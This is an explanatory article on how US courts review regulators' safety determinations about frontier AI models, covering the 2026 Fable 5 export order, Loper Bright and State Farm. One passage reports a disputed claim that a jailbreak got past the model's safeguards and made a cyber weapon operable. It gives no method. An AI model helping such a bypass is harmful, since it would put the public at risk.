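# Judicial deference to regulators' safety determinations on frontier AI systems

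## What a safety determination is and how it reaches a court

Judicial deference is the weight that a court gives to a government agency's conclusion because the agency reached it. Courts have applied the idea for decades in disputes over drugs, pesticides and nuclear plants, where agencies have scientific staff that courts lack. Disputes over frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, are much newer. In 2026 the US government restricted access to two models and shut their developer, Anthropic, out of military purchasing. Anthropic sued over the purchasing measures, and one of its customers sued over the access restriction. In such cases the developer usually disagrees with officials about the danger, and a judge who cannot run the tests must decide how much weight to give the officials' view.

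A safety determination is an official finding, with legal consequences, that an AI model or its developer does or does not pose a stated danger. Without those consequences, a court has nothing to review. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models under agreements with developers but has no authority to restrict them, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A bad CAISI result may embarrass a developer, but it becomes a safety determination only when an official with power over the model acts on it.

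The simplest safety determination is an order that stops a release or withdraws a model already on sale. A risk designation applies to the developer rather than the model, and an exclusion from government purchasing leaves the model on sale to everyone else. Anthropic faced both on February 27, 2026, when the Defense Secretary announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology (Harris and Cho, 2026, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*).

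An export restriction can also make a model unavailable to everyone. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of security users, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Commerce imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses to notify one company privately of a new licence requirement. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, according to Harris and Cho, though S&P Global (2026) in mid-July described the change as a partial reversal.

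A determination can also favour the developer, when an agency finds that a model is safe enough, as every approval under a licensing system would. The plaintiff is then somebody else, perhaps a rival company or a state government, and must first show a concrete injury of its own, which is hard when the injury is an attack that may never happen. Challenging an agency's decision not to act against a model is harder still, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce.

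### The biological-weapon order

Suppose an agency tests a new model before its release. Staff recruit forty people with no laboratory training and give them written tasks based on steps in making a pathogen. Half use the model, half use an ordinary search engine, and the group with the model does better. The agency finds that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon and orders the developer to stop the release. The developer sues because its own larger study found no clear difference and it believes its safeguards would block such requests anyway.

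Deference concerns how much weight a court gives the agency's finding. A judge who defers asks whether a reasonable official could have relied on the forty-person study, and may uphold the order even if she finds the developer's study more convincing. In de novo review, she would decide the question herself and would not be bound by the agency's answer.

The presumption of regularity concerns how the agency reached its finding. Suppose the developer alleges that officials chose to issue the order before anyone ran a test, because a competitor had complained. The court presumes that officials acted properly and for the reasons they gave, unless the developer produces clear evidence otherwise. The quality of the forty-person study does not directly affect this presumption.

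The burden of proof decides who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A study of forty people may be too small to show anything, and the developer's study may also have faults. On that evidence, the court strikes down the order if the agency must prove danger, but upholds it if the developer must prove safety.

Each of these can change without the others changing. A judge can accept that officials were entirely honest and still find their science weak. Congress could require the developer to prove safety and also tell the judge to decide de novo whether the developer has done so. The burden of proof arises twice, once before the agency and once in court. A statute may require the agency to prove danger in its own proceeding, but a developer who then sues will ordinarily have to show the court that the agency acted unlawfully. A judge who upholds an order mainly because the developer failed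 to show this may still write that she "defers" to the agency.

The June export order raised all three matters. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Deference concerns how far a judge should accept the government's account of that dispute.

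The motive for the order is also in question. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before Commerce sent the letter. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, would neither confirm nor deny this to a House committee but insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. A court that applied the presumption of regularity would begin from Kessler's account. Anthropic itself suspects that no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. If so, placing the burden on the developer to prove its safeguards complete would decide the case against it before the court heard any evidence.

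### From the order to the courtroom

Most challenges to federal agencies go through the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. Section 704 lets courts review "final agency action" for which the challenger has no other adequate remedy. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) the Supreme Court set two conditions for finality. The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so a tentative or interim step does not count, and it must fix rights or obligations or have other legal consequences. The order in the biological-weapon case meets both conditions, but a draft test report or an official's email expressing concern meets neither.

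Much of what the US government now does with frontier models stops short of a formal order. According to Sacks, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it. If Anthropic had agreed, it would have had no order to challenge. The testing framework under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, raises a similar difficulty. Developers take part voluntarily and can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls this voluntary arrangement a de facto licensing system. Kessler gave that reading some support when he told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stray from the order's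 pathway. A developer that held back a model under such pressure would need to persuade a court that official advice had legal consequences. Courts take a practical view of finality, but the developer would still start at a disadvantage.

Once the case is properly in court, the judge works from the administrative record, which is the set of documents the agency had when it decided. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) that this record, not new evidence, is the normal basis for review. In the biological-weapon case, the record would contain the test protocol, the forty sets of results, whatever the developer submitted and the agency's written reasons. If the developer runs a better experiment a month after the order, the judge will normally not consider it, and the developer has to ask the agency to reconsider. The agency cannot add new justifications later either, because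 under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) a court judges an order on the grounds the agency gave when it made the order.

That rule would have put Commerce in a difficult position in June. Anthropic's statement describes a letter with no specific details of the national security concern and says officials conveyed evidence only verbally. Kessler told the House committee that CAISI, not BIS, is responsible for assessing models. The Atlantic Council has proposed that BIS restrict a model only on a written CAISI finding, which would at least give a judge a document to review.

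Section 706 of the APA lists the grounds on which a court must set an agency's action aside. Applied to the biological-weapon order, they are:

- The order is arbitrary or capricious, or otherwise contrary to law. The agency may have ignored the developer's larger study, or never explained why a gain on written tasks implies a gain in the laboratory.
- The order violates a constitutional right, for example because the agency gave the developer no fair chance to respond.
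- The agency lacked statutory authority. Perhaps Congress gave it power over cyberattacks and nothing else.
- The agency skipped a procedure that the law requires, such as notice or consultation with another department.
- Substantial evidence does not support the order, meaning that no reasonable person could accept the agency's findings of fact on the evidence in the record. Under the APA this ground applies where a statute requires a formal hearing, though Congress sometimes writes the same test into other statutes.
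- The facts do not warrant the order, in the rare case where the court may try the facts de novo.

Only some of these grounds involve the science. A developer can win on authority or procedure without showing that its model is harmless, and the judge need not form a view on whether it is.

A successful challenger usually gets remand, vacatur or both. Remand sends the matter back to the agency for another decision, and vacatur cancels the order. Federal courts commonly do both, but in *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993) the appeals court in Washington set out a test for when a judge may remand and leave a flawed order in force. The judge weighs how serious the flaw is against the disruption that vacatur would cause. In the biological-weapon case, this choice may matter more than the rest of the judgment. If the judge vacates, the developer can release the model while the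 agency rewrites its reasons, and nobody can recall model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once they are published. If the judge only remands, an order already held unlawful keeps the developer out of its market. Either way, the agency may reissue the same order with better reasons.

Delay also harms developers, so they ask for interim relief, either a stay under section 705 of the APA or a preliminary injunction. The court asks whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and where the balance of hardship and the public interest lie. Going by Harris and Cho's dates, the judge in Anthropic's California suit over one of the Pentagon designations granted a preliminary injunction 17 days after the company filed, while final judgment took more than five months.

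Export restrictions largely escape this path. Under section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the APA's provisions on rulemaking and on judicial review (sections 701 to 706) do not apply to Commerce's functions under the export control statute, with two narrow exceptions. A challenger can still argue that the agency violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers, though the Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that the second kind of claim rarely succeeds. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, made roughly that kind of claim when it sued on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), the company argues that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may have nothing left to vacate.

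### Who holds which powers in December 2026

The bodies with some power over frontier models, or some part in testing them, are these:

- BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single developer by private letter, without the interagency process that governs licence applications.
- CAISI, which now has the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests models on a budget of $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).
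- The Defense Department can remove a supplier's products from its own systems as a supply-chain risk, a power that a federal appeals court upheld against Anthropic in September.
- The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*, though the September accord in which six companies agreed to audits is voluntary.
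- California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, under a statute in effect since January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act, its own frontier AI safety statute, takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam, who surveys all three state laws.
- The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act, and can fine one that refuses.

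California may go further. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert group to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, as part of an effort to create a "kill switch" for rogue models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

No federal statute expressly lets an agency halt a frontier model because the model is dangerous. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Pillsbury noted, and the bills that would let the Commerce Department or the Department of Homeland Security block or shut down a model had not passed by early December. The order in the biological-weapon case therefore assumes a law that Congress has not passed. For now, one agency tests models without the power to restrict them, while another has that power but leaves the testing to others. An essay in War on the Rocks treats these as two separate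 gaps and warns that an agency without clear authority will use emergency tools that are poorly suited to the problem.

The June letter was arguably such a tool. Rozenshtein thought its legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but he also pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which would have been strange if the controls already covered it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects more sharply that a user abroad who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code, and that BIS itself has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. If such an exchange is not an export, most of what the letter covered was outside the statute, however dangerous the model was.

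## Who decides what an AI safety statute means

Whether an answer from Fable 5 counts as an "export" depends on what a statute means, which testing the model cannot settle. Most safety determinations raise at least one such question, because an agency must conclude that the model or the danger falls within the statute's wording before it can stop the model. In Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon designations, for example, the judges had to interpret the statutes on supply-chain risk. From 1984 to 2024, federal courts often accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute even when they would have read it differently. Courts must now interpret the statute themselves, although an exception for statutes that give an agency discretion could cover much of an AI safety law.

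### Chevron and Loper Bright

The old rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that a whole plant could count as one source, so a company could change its equipment without a permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise. The Supreme Court upheld this reading and set out two steps for judges:

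1. Decide whether Congress directly addressed the precise question. If it did, the court and the agency must both follow its answer.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous on the question, ask only whether the agency's answer is a permissible reading. The judge must uphold a permissible reading even if she would have chosen another.

In *Chevron*, the Supreme Court reasoned that when Congress leaves a gap in a statute, it gives the agency power to fill it. Courts later cited the decision more than 18,000 times, according to Craig's *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2025).

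In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six Supreme Court justices voted to overrule *Chevron*. The case arose because the National Marine Fisheries Service required some fishing crews to pay for the observers it placed on their boats, which the statute did not clearly authorise. Chief Justice Roberts relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". He wrote that a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it, and that judges must find it with the ordinary tools of interpretation. An unclear word does not by itself show that Congress wanted the agency to choose its meaning. Earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* stay in force. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court confirmed that judges review an agency's interpretation of a statute de novo.

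Under *Chevron*, an agency could change its reading of "frontier model" as the technology changed, provided each new reading was permissible. Now, once a court has determined the term's best meaning, later officials must follow it until Congress amends the statute.

An agency's view can still persuade a court. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a judge decides how much weight to give an agency's interpretation by considering how thoroughly the agency examined the question, whether its reasoning is sound and whether it has kept to the same view. Roberts added that an interpretation is especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time of the statute, and especially informative if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. The interpretation behind the June letter would do badly on consistency, given BIS's earlier position on cloud computing. A new AI agency could do better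 by publishing its interpretation of "catastrophic risk" soon after the statute passed and then keeping to it.

Judges disagree about how much room this leaves. In *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, began with the agency's interpretation and asked whether it deserved respect. When the full court declined to rehear the case, Judge Patrick Bumatay objected that the panel had revived *Chevron* and should have begun with the statute. Mulvey and Pepson side with Bumatay in *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026). Mulvey was a lead lawyer on the winning side in *Loper Bright*. They argue that an agency's practice counts only as evidence of what the words meant when Congress enacted them. If they are right, technical expertise would add little weight to an agency's reading of a new AI statute, because the agency would have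 no established practice.

### When Congress leaves the choice to the agency

*Loper Bright* also accepts that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency a choice. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025) note that some readers saw more room for agencies in two paragraphs on this point than in the rest of the opinion. The Court gave three kinds of example, which an AI statute could easily copy:

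- Congress tells the agency to define a term. The statute might say that "frontier model" has whatever meaning the Commerce Secretary gives it by rule.
- Congress creates a scheme and tells the agency to fill in the details, such as the tests that developers must run before release.
- Congress uses a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", as in a power to require "appropriate" safeguards.

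Here the judge still decides the limits of the agency's power, but within those limits she applies only arbitrary-and-capricious review. For example, an agency with power to require "appropriate" safeguards could choose between monitoring users more closely and filtering biology questions more strictly, and the judge would ask whether it had explained its choice rationally.

In *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland* (2024), an immigration case about the phrase "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship", Judge Amul Thapar took a narrow view of when courts should find such a delegation. He pointed out that the statutes *Loper Bright* cited use broad language but also contain words that expressly tell the agency to exercise judgment. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Can There Still Be "Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright"?* endorses his approach on the ground that a looser one would again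 treat ambiguity as delegation.

Sohoni, in *Chevron's Legacy*, reads the same examples more broadly. She observes that none of the statutes contains a set formula and concludes that Congress does not need one. Goodson (2024), in *Discretion Is Not (Chevron) Deference*, likewise separates ambiguous words, whose meaning courts now decide, from plainly broad words, which confer discretion because they are broad. Adrian Vermeule goes furthest, suggesting in The New Digest's *Chevron By Any Other Name* that lawyers can relabel many, perhaps all, of the old *Chevron* cases as delegation cases. A tax lawyer on a panel covered by Shaw (2026), in *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami'*, took a middle position, that a general power to make rules does not earn deference but a power that includes some discretion can.

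Thapar's view seems closer to what the Supreme Court did in *Loper Bright*, since the Court's examples address the agency directly. Vermeule's view would undo most of that decision. The Court has not yet chosen between them, so drafters of an AI statute cannot safely assume that a broad word will be enough.

### Sorting the terms of an AI statute

Suppose Congress defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold used in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The scope of that definition is a question of law, so a judge would decide, for instance, whether the computing used to fine-tune a model after its main training run counts towards the total. The agency would find out how much computing the developer used. If Congress instead told the Commerce Secretary to define the term, the Secretary could set the threshold and raise it as models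 improved. The judge could then reject the definition only if it went outside the statute or lacked a rational explanation.

"Reasonable safeguards" is harder to classify, and the answer depends largely on whether the statute addresses the agency or developers. If the agency may order "such safeguards as the Secretary considers reasonable", the Secretary decides under both the narrow and the broad readings of *Loper Bright*. If the statute says only that "developers shall maintain reasonable safeguards", Thapar's approach leaves the standard to the courts, which apply similar standards of reasonable care in negligence cases. On the broader reading, an agency with power to enforce that duty might be able to decide what the duty requires.

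"Catastrophic risk" and "imminent" mostly raise mixed questions, which are about whether a set of facts meets a legal standard. If the statute behind the biological-weapon order allows an emergency halt only when the danger is "imminent", the judge would decide whether that word means within days or covers a danger that could arise at any time after release. Someone must then decide whether the results of the forty-person study show a danger that is imminent in that sense. That depends partly on a forecast, and courts review forecasts under separate rules.

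In *Seven County*, the Court considered a federal law that requires a "detailed" statement of the environmental effects of major projects. It held that judges decide what "detailed" means, but it left to the agency, as a largely factual question, which details a given statement needs. By analogy, a judge would decide what makes a risk "catastrophic", and the agency would have room to decide which test results matter.

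The Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026) also favoured the agency, though for a narrower reason. The justices unanimously told appeals courts to uphold the immigration board's decision on whether undisputed facts about an asylum seeker's treatment amount to "persecution" if substantial evidence supports it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026), they relied on the history of the immigration statute, which suggested that Congress wanted deference on the whole determination, and addressed the *Loper Bright* argument in a footnote. An AI statute would have no such history, but Congress could write a standard of review into the text. If it did not, the developer would argue for de novo review and the agency would cite *Urias-Orellana*, and neither could be confident of winning.

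### What courts have done since 2024

Goodwin and Holm (2026) provide the most detailed count in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, published by the Center for Progressive Reform, which generally supports regulation. They examined 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright* and recorded whether each court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute.

| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency's reading upheld |
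|---|---|---|
| An earlier *Chevron* decision had already settled it | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 |
| Congress had delegated discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 |
| All cases | 91 | 52 |

Agencies won 57% of the time. In the group of 49, courts used at least one *Skidmore* factor in 15 cases, and agencies won eight of them, about the same rate as in the rest of the group. An agency would apparently gain far more from a finding of delegation than from an appeal to its expertise. However, the 16 wins in 18 delegation cases are a small sample, and they may overstate the effect of delegation, because a judge who already finds the agency's position sensible may be readier to say that Congress left the choice to the agency.

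*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) found that federal appeals courts upheld 71% of the 1,558 agency interpretations they reviewed under or alongside *Chevron* between 2003 and 2013. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats the later drop in agencies' win rate as evidence that courts are stopping agencies that exceed their powers. A Justice Department lawyer on the panel that Shaw covered saw less change, saying that agencies still win about 60% of cases.

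None of these percentages can isolate the effect of the new rule, because agencies may have abandoned their weaker positions after 2024 and opponents may have brought suits they would once have thought hopeless. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of about 500,000 published federal decisions, acknowledges many such obstacles to inferring the effect of deference from win rates, though it argues that careful analysis can recover more than one might expect. A single case can sometimes show the effect more directly. *Loper Bright in Action* (2025), from the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, describes litigation brought by the Restaurant Law Center in which a trial court applied *Chevron* and upheld a Labor Department rule, and the appeals court then applied *Loper Bright* and vacated it.

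In Craig's count of the first six months, courts stayed, remanded, vacated or enjoined new rules in 31 of 37 decisions, although she thinks many of those rules were vulnerable anyway. They upheld 54 of 76 agency orders, a category that includes permits and enforcement actions. Craig attributes the gap to the fact that orders usually apply a statute in a routine way, while new rules often take it in a new direction. A decision to stop one frontier model would be an order, but the first such order would have more in common with a new rule, so the success rate for orders may not apply to it.

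### Old statutes and major questions

The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle for an agency that relies on a general or older statute. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a court will not accept that Congress gave an agency power over a matter of vast economic and political significance unless the statute clearly grants it. Suppose an agency used a 1970s law on hazardous products to require a licence for every frontier model. A judge would ordinarily ask whether "product" can include a model, but under the doctrine she would also look for clear words showing that Congress meant the agency to license the whole industry. The agency would struggle to argue that frontier AI is too minor for the doctrine to apply.

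It is less clear how far the major questions doctrine reaches into foreign affairs, where the June letter belongs. Justice Kavanaugh, in a 2025 opinion quoted by Mulvey and Pepson, described it as a presumption about "the domestic sphere". In the litigation over President Trump's tariffs, the government argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs, but its lawyer conceded at the Supreme Court that it might have some role, according to Shaw. In February 2026 the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency powers statute behind the tariffs did not authorise them. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, so a developer challenging an export restriction could not treat its application to foreign affairs as settled.

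*Loper Bright* may not apply to export restrictions. As Sohoni stresses, its holding rests on section 706 of the APA, which the export control statute excludes. A judge might still feel bound to decide independently what "export" means, because Roberts also drew on the constitutional role of the courts. But if she could ask only whether Commerce had acted wholly outside its powers, she might uphold the letter on a merely plausible reading of the statute.

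### State courts and state AI laws

*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute about federal agencies, so it does not bind state courts reading their own states' laws. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made this point about an earlier California AI bill in *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). Craig found that state courts largely kept their own rules on deference. Hawaii's Supreme Court strongly criticised *Loper Bright*, while courts in states that had already rejected deference tended to approve of it. A developer cannot avoid a state's rules by suing in federal court, since federal judges ordinarily read a state's law as its highest court would.

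California's rule comes from *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), a dispute over a tax agency's published summary of its lawyers' advice. The California Supreme Court held that judges decide what a statute means and give the agency's view weight that depends on the circumstances. The view gets more weight if the subject is technical, if senior officials considered the question carefully and if the agency has been consistent. Judges defer more to a regulation that an agency makes under delegated lawmaking power. They ask whether it falls within that power and is reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose.

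The state's frontier AI law delegates little power. It sets the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model and defines "catastrophic risk" using figures such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. A state department can recommend changes to the definitions, but only the legislature can make them. The attorney general enforces the law by suing for penalties, so a judge would interpret its terms independently and owe the attorney general's reading, at most, the respect described in *Yamaha*.

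Under *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance* (1980), New York courts accept an agency's interpretation of a statute, unless it is irrational or unreasonable, when the question depends on specialised practice or the evaluation of facts. They owe the agency no deference when the question depends only on reading the statute and working out what the legislature intended. The RAISE Act's oversight office would therefore have more influence over whether a safety test was adequate than over which companies the Act covers.

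Illinois gives agencies the most deference of the three. Its Supreme Court held in *Illinois Consolidated Telephone Co. v. Illinois Commerce Commission* (1983) that courts should give substantial weight to an agency's reading of the statute it administers, though an erroneous reading does not bind them. Under *AFM Messenger Service v. Department of Employment Security* (2001), a court overturns an agency's decision on a mixed question of law and fact only if the decision is clearly erroneous. A developer contesting an official finding that it had failed its audit duties would therefore probably face a harder case in Illinois than in California.

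### Does the end of Chevron weaken AI regulation?

In her dissent in *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan warned that courts would now make scientific and technical judgments in every field of regulation, and she named the rules that constrain AI as one example. She argued that statutes always contain gaps and that judges would fill them with less knowledge than agencies have. Ball thinks the decision was correct but shares some of this worry. He expects different courts to read the same law differently, and he doubts that the Supreme Court wants to take up technical questions, given how often it has avoided deciding disputes about the internet.

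*Chevron* could also support looser regulation. The rule it upheld in 1984 loosened requirements for polluting plants. An administration that wanted to regulate AI developers lightly could have used the same deference to defend a narrow reading of a safety statute, and the end of *Chevron* removes that option too.

The main reply to Kagan is that Congress can delegate explicitly. Because *Loper Bright* rests on the APA rather than the Constitution, Congress can give an agency power to define terms, and Ball notes that it could even write *Chevron* deference into a particular law. Such a grant would also let the agency update a definition without new legislation. Passing the law in the first place is the larger difficulty, but courts could also limit the grant. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch regard *Chevron* deference as unconstitutional, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Court upheld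 a broad delegation only after reading the word "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum on the charges an agency could impose. A statute that let an agency block any model it considered "unsafe", without further guidance, would give judges reason to add their own limits.

Until it does, officials may prefer methods that keep statutory questions away from judges. Ball warned in 2024 that regulators would turn to guidance and informal requests, which he called "governance by email". The administration first approached Anthropic about Fable 5 with an informal request, before the June letter.

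## How courts review technical findings and forecasts of risk

After interpreting an AI statute, a judge must still decide whether the agency's evidence supports its order. *Loper Bright* gave judges no new power over that question. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that section 706 of the APA requires deferential review of an agency's policy choices and findings of fact. William Schultz, a lawyer who helped plan a 2025 workshop on the decision, expected courts to generally keep deferring to the science, according to the National Academies' *Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making* (2025).

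Howard Shelanski, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations under President Obama, used coal dust to explain the boundary at the same workshop. How often a given concentration of dust causes lung disease is a scientific question, but which concentration counts as "dangerous" is a policy question. In the biological-weapon case, how much the model affected the forty recruits' scores is a scientific question. Whether an effect of that size justifies stopping the release is a policy choice, and the meaning of "imminent" is a question of law.

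Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, argues that a judge must first identify the agency's power in the statute and determine its limits de novo, and should then defer heavily to the agency's reasoning. If she began by asking whether officials could reasonably call the danger imminent, she would in effect let them define "imminent", which *Loper Bright* forbids. Bolinder cites the trial court's later ruling in *Relentless*, the companion case to *Loper Bright*, as a warning of how easily this happens.

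### The *State Farm* test

The usual test of an agency's reasoning comes from the Supreme Court's June 1983 *State Farm* decision on car safety. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people without any action on their part. It estimated that the devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year and expected 60% of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and owners could permanently detach most of those belts. NHTSA decided that it could no longer predict a significant rise in belt use and withdrew the requirement, which would have cost about $1 billion. An insurance company sued, and the Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary.

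The justices listed four faults that will normally make an agency's decision arbitrary. In the biological-weapon case, they might look like this:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. The statute concerns weapons, but officials also counted the model's effect on jobs.
- The agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. The developer offered to block questions about pathogens, and the agency never discussed whether that would remove the danger.
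- The agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence. Officials wrote that novices had carried out the steps in a laboratory, when the record contains only written answers.
- The conclusion is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it. Officials reasoned from a modest rise in test scores that any user could build a weapon within a week.

NHTSA lost on airbags because it had failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. It objected to detachable belts and still accepted that airbags worked, yet it never discussed requiring airbags alone. All nine justices found this arbitrary. Government lawyers offered reasons against airbags in court, but under the *Chenery* rule these came too late. An agency need not discuss every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to discuss airbags because the existing rule already allowed them. A developer should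 therefore put its proposed safeguard before the agency, with test results, while the agency is still deciding. The agency would find it especially hard to ignore a safeguard it had already accepted for a rival's model.

The justices divided 5 to 4 on seatbelts, where the evidence was less certain. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA doubted that this would hold nationwide, because the buyers were not typical and their cars would not start with the belt undone. The majority accepted this doubt and held that the agency should decide how far a field study generalises. It still ruled against NHTSA, because the agency had overlooked that a driver who does nothing stays belted with an attached automatic belt but unbelted with a manual one. The Supreme Court added that an agency may act under serious uncertainty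 but cannot merely recite "substantial uncertainty" as its reason. It must explain the evidence it has and, as a rule, why it acted before looking for more.

On that reasoning, the agency, not the judge, would decide whether gains on written tasks predict gains in the laboratory. A court could still set aside the order if the agency ignored something obvious, such as the practice needed to keep live cultures free of contamination. The agency would also have to explain why it could not wait for a larger trial. The risk of an irreversible release is a strong reason not to wait if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, but a much weaker one if users will reach the model only through the developer's servers.

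The same standard applies when an agency removes a restriction. The car manufacturers argued for more lenient review of a withdrawal, but the Court disagreed. If an agency cleared a model it had earlier blocked, a challenger with a concrete injury could demand the same quality of explanation that the developer could have demanded for the original order.

Judges can apply *State Farm* more or less strictly. Bolinder thinks the test should be lenient. He relies partly on a 1936 opinion in which Justice Cardozo wrote that a court may reject a regulator's choice only if it appears to be "the expression of a whim". The seatbelt half of *State Farm* fits that standard poorly, because NHTSA had given reasons that four justices thought adequate. Much of the disagreement in later cases is about how closely courts should look, and a developer's chances in court may depend on which judge hears the case.

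### Substantial evidence

Some statutes require agencies to support their findings of fact with substantial evidence, a threshold the Supreme Court called "not high" in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019). Under *Universal Camera Corp. v. NLRB* (1951), however, courts must consider the whole record, including evidence that weakens the agency's case. The test rarely demands more than arbitrary-and-capricious review. In *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Board of Governors* (1984), the D.C. Circuit held that the two tests require the same amount of factual support.

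Suppose 12 of the 20 recruits who used the model completed the written tasks, compared with 7 of the 20 who used a search engine. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five. A scientific journal would probably not accept this as proof that the model helps novices. A court might accept it as substantial evidence, because the law does not hold agencies to the level of confidence scientists usually require. The agency's position would be stronger if its own biologists had explained in the record why the tasks covered the hardest steps in making the pathogen.

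The agency has to say why it gave the developer's larger study less weight. It might answer that the developer chose easier tasks, or tested a version of the model whose safeguards users can remove. The answer does not have to persuade the judge. In *Bowman Transportation v. Arkansas-Best Freight System* (1974), a trial court had set aside a decision of the Interstate Commerce Commission because it found the Commission's reasons for discounting some trucking companies' evidence too weak. The Supreme Court reversed. It said that the inquiry into the facts should be "searching and careful" but that the standard of review is narrow, and that judges should not substitute their judgment for the agency's. An agency that gives a debatable reason for discounting the developer's study will therefore usually win, but it will probably lose if it never mentions the study.

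### *Baltimore Gas* and the zero-release assumption

The forty-person study measured something that had happened, but regulators must often predict something that nobody has yet observed. The leading case on such predictions is *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), which the Supreme Court decided 18 days before *State Farm*.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. To avoid studying the whole life of nuclear fuel again each time it licensed a plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put standard figures in a single table, Table S-3. The table listed the land use, water use and radioactive releases associated with a year's fuel for a typical reactor. For long-term storage of the most dangerous waste, the Commission assumed that nothing would escape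 once the waste was sealed underground, which the parties called the zero-release assumption. No permanent repository existed at the time, and the boards that licensed individual plants could not reopen this assumption.

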